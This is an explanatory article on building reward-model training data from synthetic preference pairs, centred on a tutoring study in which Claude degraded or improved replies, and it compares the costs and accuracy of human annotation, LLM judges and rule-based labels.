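|---|---|
| Original | You added the tops and the bottoms separately. Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? |
| Mistake not identified | Good work! How did you find that one? |
| No step-by-step guidance | You added the tops and the bottoms separately. Do it again properly. |
| Misunderstanding not targeted | Not quite. Can you read the question again? |
| Answer revealed | You added the tops and the bottoms separately. The answer is 5/6. |
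| Unclear | With the tops and bottoms, is it more, the half, than what you did? |

Claude improved the weaker replies, again one aspect at a time, and also wrote a version improved in every aspect. This version ranked above those with a single improvement, which ranked above the original. Another group of pairs used factually wrong or generally poor replies as the rejected ones. Petukhova and Kochmar kept a random 854 of its 52,540 pairs so that easy comparisons wouldn't dominate the data.

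| Synthetic group | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One aspect made worse (five aspects, 578 each) | 2,890 |
| One aspect improved (four aspects, 833 each) | 3,332 |
| All aspects improved, against the original or a single improvement | 4,270 |
| Factually wrong or generally poor reply rejected | 854 |
| Total | 11,346 |

Replies with a single degraded aspect therefore account for only a quarter of the synthetic data.

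Two annotators each checked about 127 of the pairs and agreed with the intended order on 97% and 92% of them. As an LLM judge, Claude matched human preferences on only 66% of 337 existing pairs. Most of those 337 pairs were close calls, so the comparison doesn't prove that Claude is better at writing such pairs than at judging them.

### What each group of pairs taught

The final test had 414 human preferences. Annotators judged 337 of them directly, and the rest were inferred from those judgements, on the assumption that if reply A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The table shows how often three small reward models agreed with these preferences.

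| Training pairs | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human ratings | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Synthetic | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Both sets | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Ratings, plus improved targeting | 74% | 69% | 68% |
| Ratings, plus improved mistake identification | 74% | 70% | 70% |

Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 64% on the same test. Even the smallest tutoring model scored higher, whichever kind of data it was trained on.

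The synthetic set was almost four times as large as the rating-based one and gave the same accuracy. Nobody trained on a smaller sample of it, so it is unclear whether it needed to be that large. The mistakes made by the two versions of the smallest model overlapped by only about 30%. Even so, training on both sets hardly changed the accuracy.

Petukhova and Kochmar then added the synthetic groups to the rating-based pairs one at a time. These are the results for the smallest model, which scored 68% without any synthetic pairs:

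| Aspect | Replies made worse | Replies improved |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and coherence | 73% | 69% |
| Targeting the misunderstanding | 71% | 74% |
| Step-by-step guidance | 71% | 69% |
| Withholding the answer | 67% | not made |
| Identifying and locating the mistake | not reported | 74% |

Adding the factually wrong or poor replies gave 70%, and the groups with every aspect improved gave between 67% and 72%.

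If the results are taken at face value, degradation taught clarity best and helped somewhat with targeting and guidance, but it did not teach the model to prefer replies that withhold the answer. The assumption that a degraded reply is worse than the original is weakest for this aspect, because the annotators thought a tutor should give the solution once hints have failed. A degraded reply that reveals the answer may therefore be better for a student who is stuck.

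The differences are too small for firm conclusions. With 414 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a reply. The two scores of 74% are the best of 14 combinations on the same test. Their p-values range from 0.005 to 0.047, depending on the statistical test, but a standard correction for 14 comparisons would require a value below 0.004. The two larger models gained at most one point from the same additions. The study is good evidence that synthetic pairs can match rating-based ones here, but weak evidence about which aspects matter most.

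### What human comparisons cost

The price of a human comparison depends on the length of the answers and on how many people judge each pair. The reward-model report *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes, and a team of fewer than 20 people finished 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Some team members were unpaid authors, so a company might pay more.

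Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use a higher figure of $1.30, which they got by dividing the $60,000 that an earlier project paid its workers by the number of conversations collected. Those workers were trying to provoke harmful answers from a model, so the figure is only a rough guide to the price of an ordinary comparison.

Longer texts take much more time. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, 29 professional annotators each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Two people judged each prompt independently, which doubles the time. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had at least three experts compare each pair of long research reports. They asked each expert to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair and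 judge no more than 30 pairs a day. At that pace, with three experts per pair, the 5,651 pairs would take 2,800 to 4,200 hours.

Disagreement between annotators makes human comparisons more expensive, because developers discard pairs without a clear winner. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes comparisons collected for Nvidia. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", with no option for a tie. Agreement between their raw judgements, measured by kappa, was only 0.489.

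The team kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart. They then dropped the 22% of the remaining pairs whose average judgement showed no preference. This raised kappa to 0.878, partly because the filter removes disagreement by design. About 70% of the pairs remained, or 7,118. At three judgements per pair, each usable pair took more than four judgements, counting those made on discarded pairs.

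Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), is more than four times as large. Specialists in science, programming or particular languages annotated 54% of it, and they probably charge more than general annotators.

People don't always agree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%). They were asked which answer they would personally like to receive, so comparisons with a factual basis may be more stable.

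### What an LLM judge costs

Most of the documented savings from automatic labels come from replacing LLM judges, not people. Scoring the Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents per prompt. Geng and colleagues avoided this cost by using model size to label the pairs. They also generated the chosen answers with a 3-billion-parameter model, which cut the computation for generating the data to about 6% of the original.

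Banerjee and colleagues report that it cost $15.56 to write conversations with two candidate answers each, using an 8-billion-parameter model, and $1,052.67 to have Qwen3-32B judge about 106,000 of the resulting pairs. Judging was expensive because Qwen3-32B compared each pair 32 times and the majority vote decided the label. On average, 92% of the votes for a pair agreed with the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label and reduced the judging cost to about $33.

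Labels that take less human labour can be less accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several labelling methods against a set of carefully verified human labels. LLM judges alone matched 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones, while people working without LLM tools matched 81% and 76%.

### A budget for 10,000 prompts

A developer with 10,000 prompts and a good answer to each would need 40,000 generations to make four degraded versions of every answer. This gives ten preference pairs per prompt, or 100,000 in total.

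Assume that each rewrite requires the model to read 1,000 tokens of instructions and text and write 400. Banerjee and colleagues paid $0.29 per million tokens read by Qwen3-32B and $0.59 per million written. The rewrites then cost

40 × $0.29 + 16 × $0.59 ≈ $21

A model with ten times the price per token would cost $210. The table compares ways of labelling the 100,000 pairs, assuming an LLM judge also reads 1,000 tokens and writes 400 per vote.

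| Source of the labels | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Construction | $0 |
| LLM judge, one vote per pair | $53 |
| LLM judge, 32 votes per pair | $1,683 |
| One person per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 | $10,000 to $70,000 |
| One person per pair, at $1.30 | $130,000 |

Labelling by construction saves only $53 compared with one vote from an inexpensive judge, so at these prices the choice between the two should depend on which labels are more accurate. The saving over human labels is much larger, though the table's figure is too high because nobody would pay people to compare all ten pairs. Comparing neighbouring versions is enough to check the order of a series, and takes four comparisons per prompt, or $4,000 to $28,000 in total at the lower prices.

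The $21 figure also depends on every rewrite succeeding. Fox and colleagues spent $1.30 per usable pair on their checked deletions. At that rate, 40,000 degraded versions would cost $52,000, which is more than the cost of many of the sets of human comparisons they were meant to replace.

The 100,000 pairs are worth much less than 100,000 independent comparisons. They involve only 10,000 prompts, and the four neighbouring pairs in each series already imply the other six labels. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If groups of m observations have an average correlation of ρ within each group, then n observations are worth about

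n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here n is 100,000 and m is 10:

| Correlation within a prompt | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 35,700 |
| 0.5 | 18,200 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

The formula applies to estimating an average, not to training a neural network, and the correlation here is unknown. It also doesn't account for links between prompts. If the same model adds the same few kinds of flaw to every answer, even pairs from different prompts are partly redundant. For the same number of generations, using 40,000 prompts with one degraded version each would give more variety, if the developer has that many good answers.

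### How many synthetic pairs replace a human one

The number of synthetic pairs needed to match one human-labelled pair varies. The best evidence comes from pairs labelled by a model or a set of rules, so it applies only indirectly to pairs made by degrading answers.

The most favourable result is in *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024). They trained a reward model on half of an existing preference dataset. A language model then wrote 64 answers to each new prompt, and the reward model selected the best and the worst as a preference pair. Training a new reward model on both the old and new pairs helped at least as much as adding the other half of the original data. Accuracy rose by up to 2.3%, compared with the figure of about 1% they give as the usual gain from doubling the data.

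By that measure, one synthetic pair was at least as useful as one human pair. But the method needs a good reward model to start with, and the gains were larger when that model was better. For two of the three datasets, it was trained on tens of thousands of human pairs. Pace and colleagues prove that if the model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with enough answers to choose from, a label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 90% when ε is 0.05, but only 50% when ε is 0.25.

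Simple rules were much less useful. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) labelled existing pairs by features such as length, reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary. On HH-RLHF, a large set of human comparisons, the combined rules matched human judgements only 53% of the time. The table shows the F1 scores, a measure similar to accuracy, when they added these labels to different amounts of human data.

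| Human-labelled pairs | Human labels only | Best result with rule-based labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| 7,236 | 56.1 | no gain |
| 14,472 | 59.5 | no gain |

Adding rule-based labels to 1,448 human pairs raised the score slightly more than doubling the human data did. But using ten times as much human data raised it by 6.4 points, far more than any number of rule-based labels did. The small gains from rule-based labels are probably overstated, because Hauptvogel and colleagues tried many quantities of labels and reported the one that scored best on the evaluation data.

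On a dataset labelled by GPT-4, adding 1,890 of the most confident rule-based labels to 2,419 original pairs raised the score from about 61 to 63.4, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. For general helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic pairs labelled by an LLM judge. The synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars.

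More synthetic data then stopped helping. At the $1,000 level, Olmo-3-7B's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. With $13,000 of human data, or 10,000 pairs, two of the three models did better than with any tested amount of synthetic data. On summaries, however, synthetic data still gave better results for all three.

An LLM judge determined these win rates. It agreed with two human checkers on 66% to 78% of the comparisons they reviewed, and it may share some biases with the judge that labelled the synthetic data. Human labels did not guarantee good training data. Training on SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, made all three models worse than they were without training.

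Mixing human and synthetic data did not work well for Banerjee and colleagues, who split $13,000 in several ways, with 95% to 99% going to human data. For summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, every mixture had a win rate between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic data. Pace and colleagues did gain from combining the two, perhaps because their reward model was trained on the same human dataset it was used to extend.

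### The human work that remains

Automatic labels still need human guidance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared data selection with and without human-verified examples to guide the LLM judges. After eight rounds, the reward model scored 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it.

**Choosing the flaws.** Before Claude degraded any replies, the tutoring annotators compared real ones. They cared a great deal about whether a reply gave a hint that makes the student think or a detailed explanation, a difference the eight ratings don't capture. All four annotators had a technical background, and Petukhova and Kochmar note that teachers or students might have other priorities.

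A check of the preference order should cover each kind of flaw separately. In the tutoring study, one annotator disagreed with the labels on about ten of roughly 127 pairs (8%). The full set came from 15 groups, about eight pairs per group. If most of the disagreements came from a single group, nearly all of that group's labels could be wrong despite the 92% overall agreement. Checking 100 pairs for each of five flaws, with three people per pair, takes 1,500 judgements, which would cost $150 to $1,050 at the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

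A reward model can do very well on unseen degraded pairs by recognising signs of the degradation, so its final test should use held-out human preferences between ordinary answers. Some of these pairs should be close in quality. The best tutoring model and an older one both scored 83% on a test of expert replies against much weaker novice ones, although they were five points apart on the 414 human preferences.

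Getting three judgements on each of 1,000 held-out pairs would cost $300 to $2,100. With the check on the order included, the human work would cost at least twenty times the $21 for writing the degraded answers. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 independent test pairs and more than 4 with the 414 in the tutoring study.
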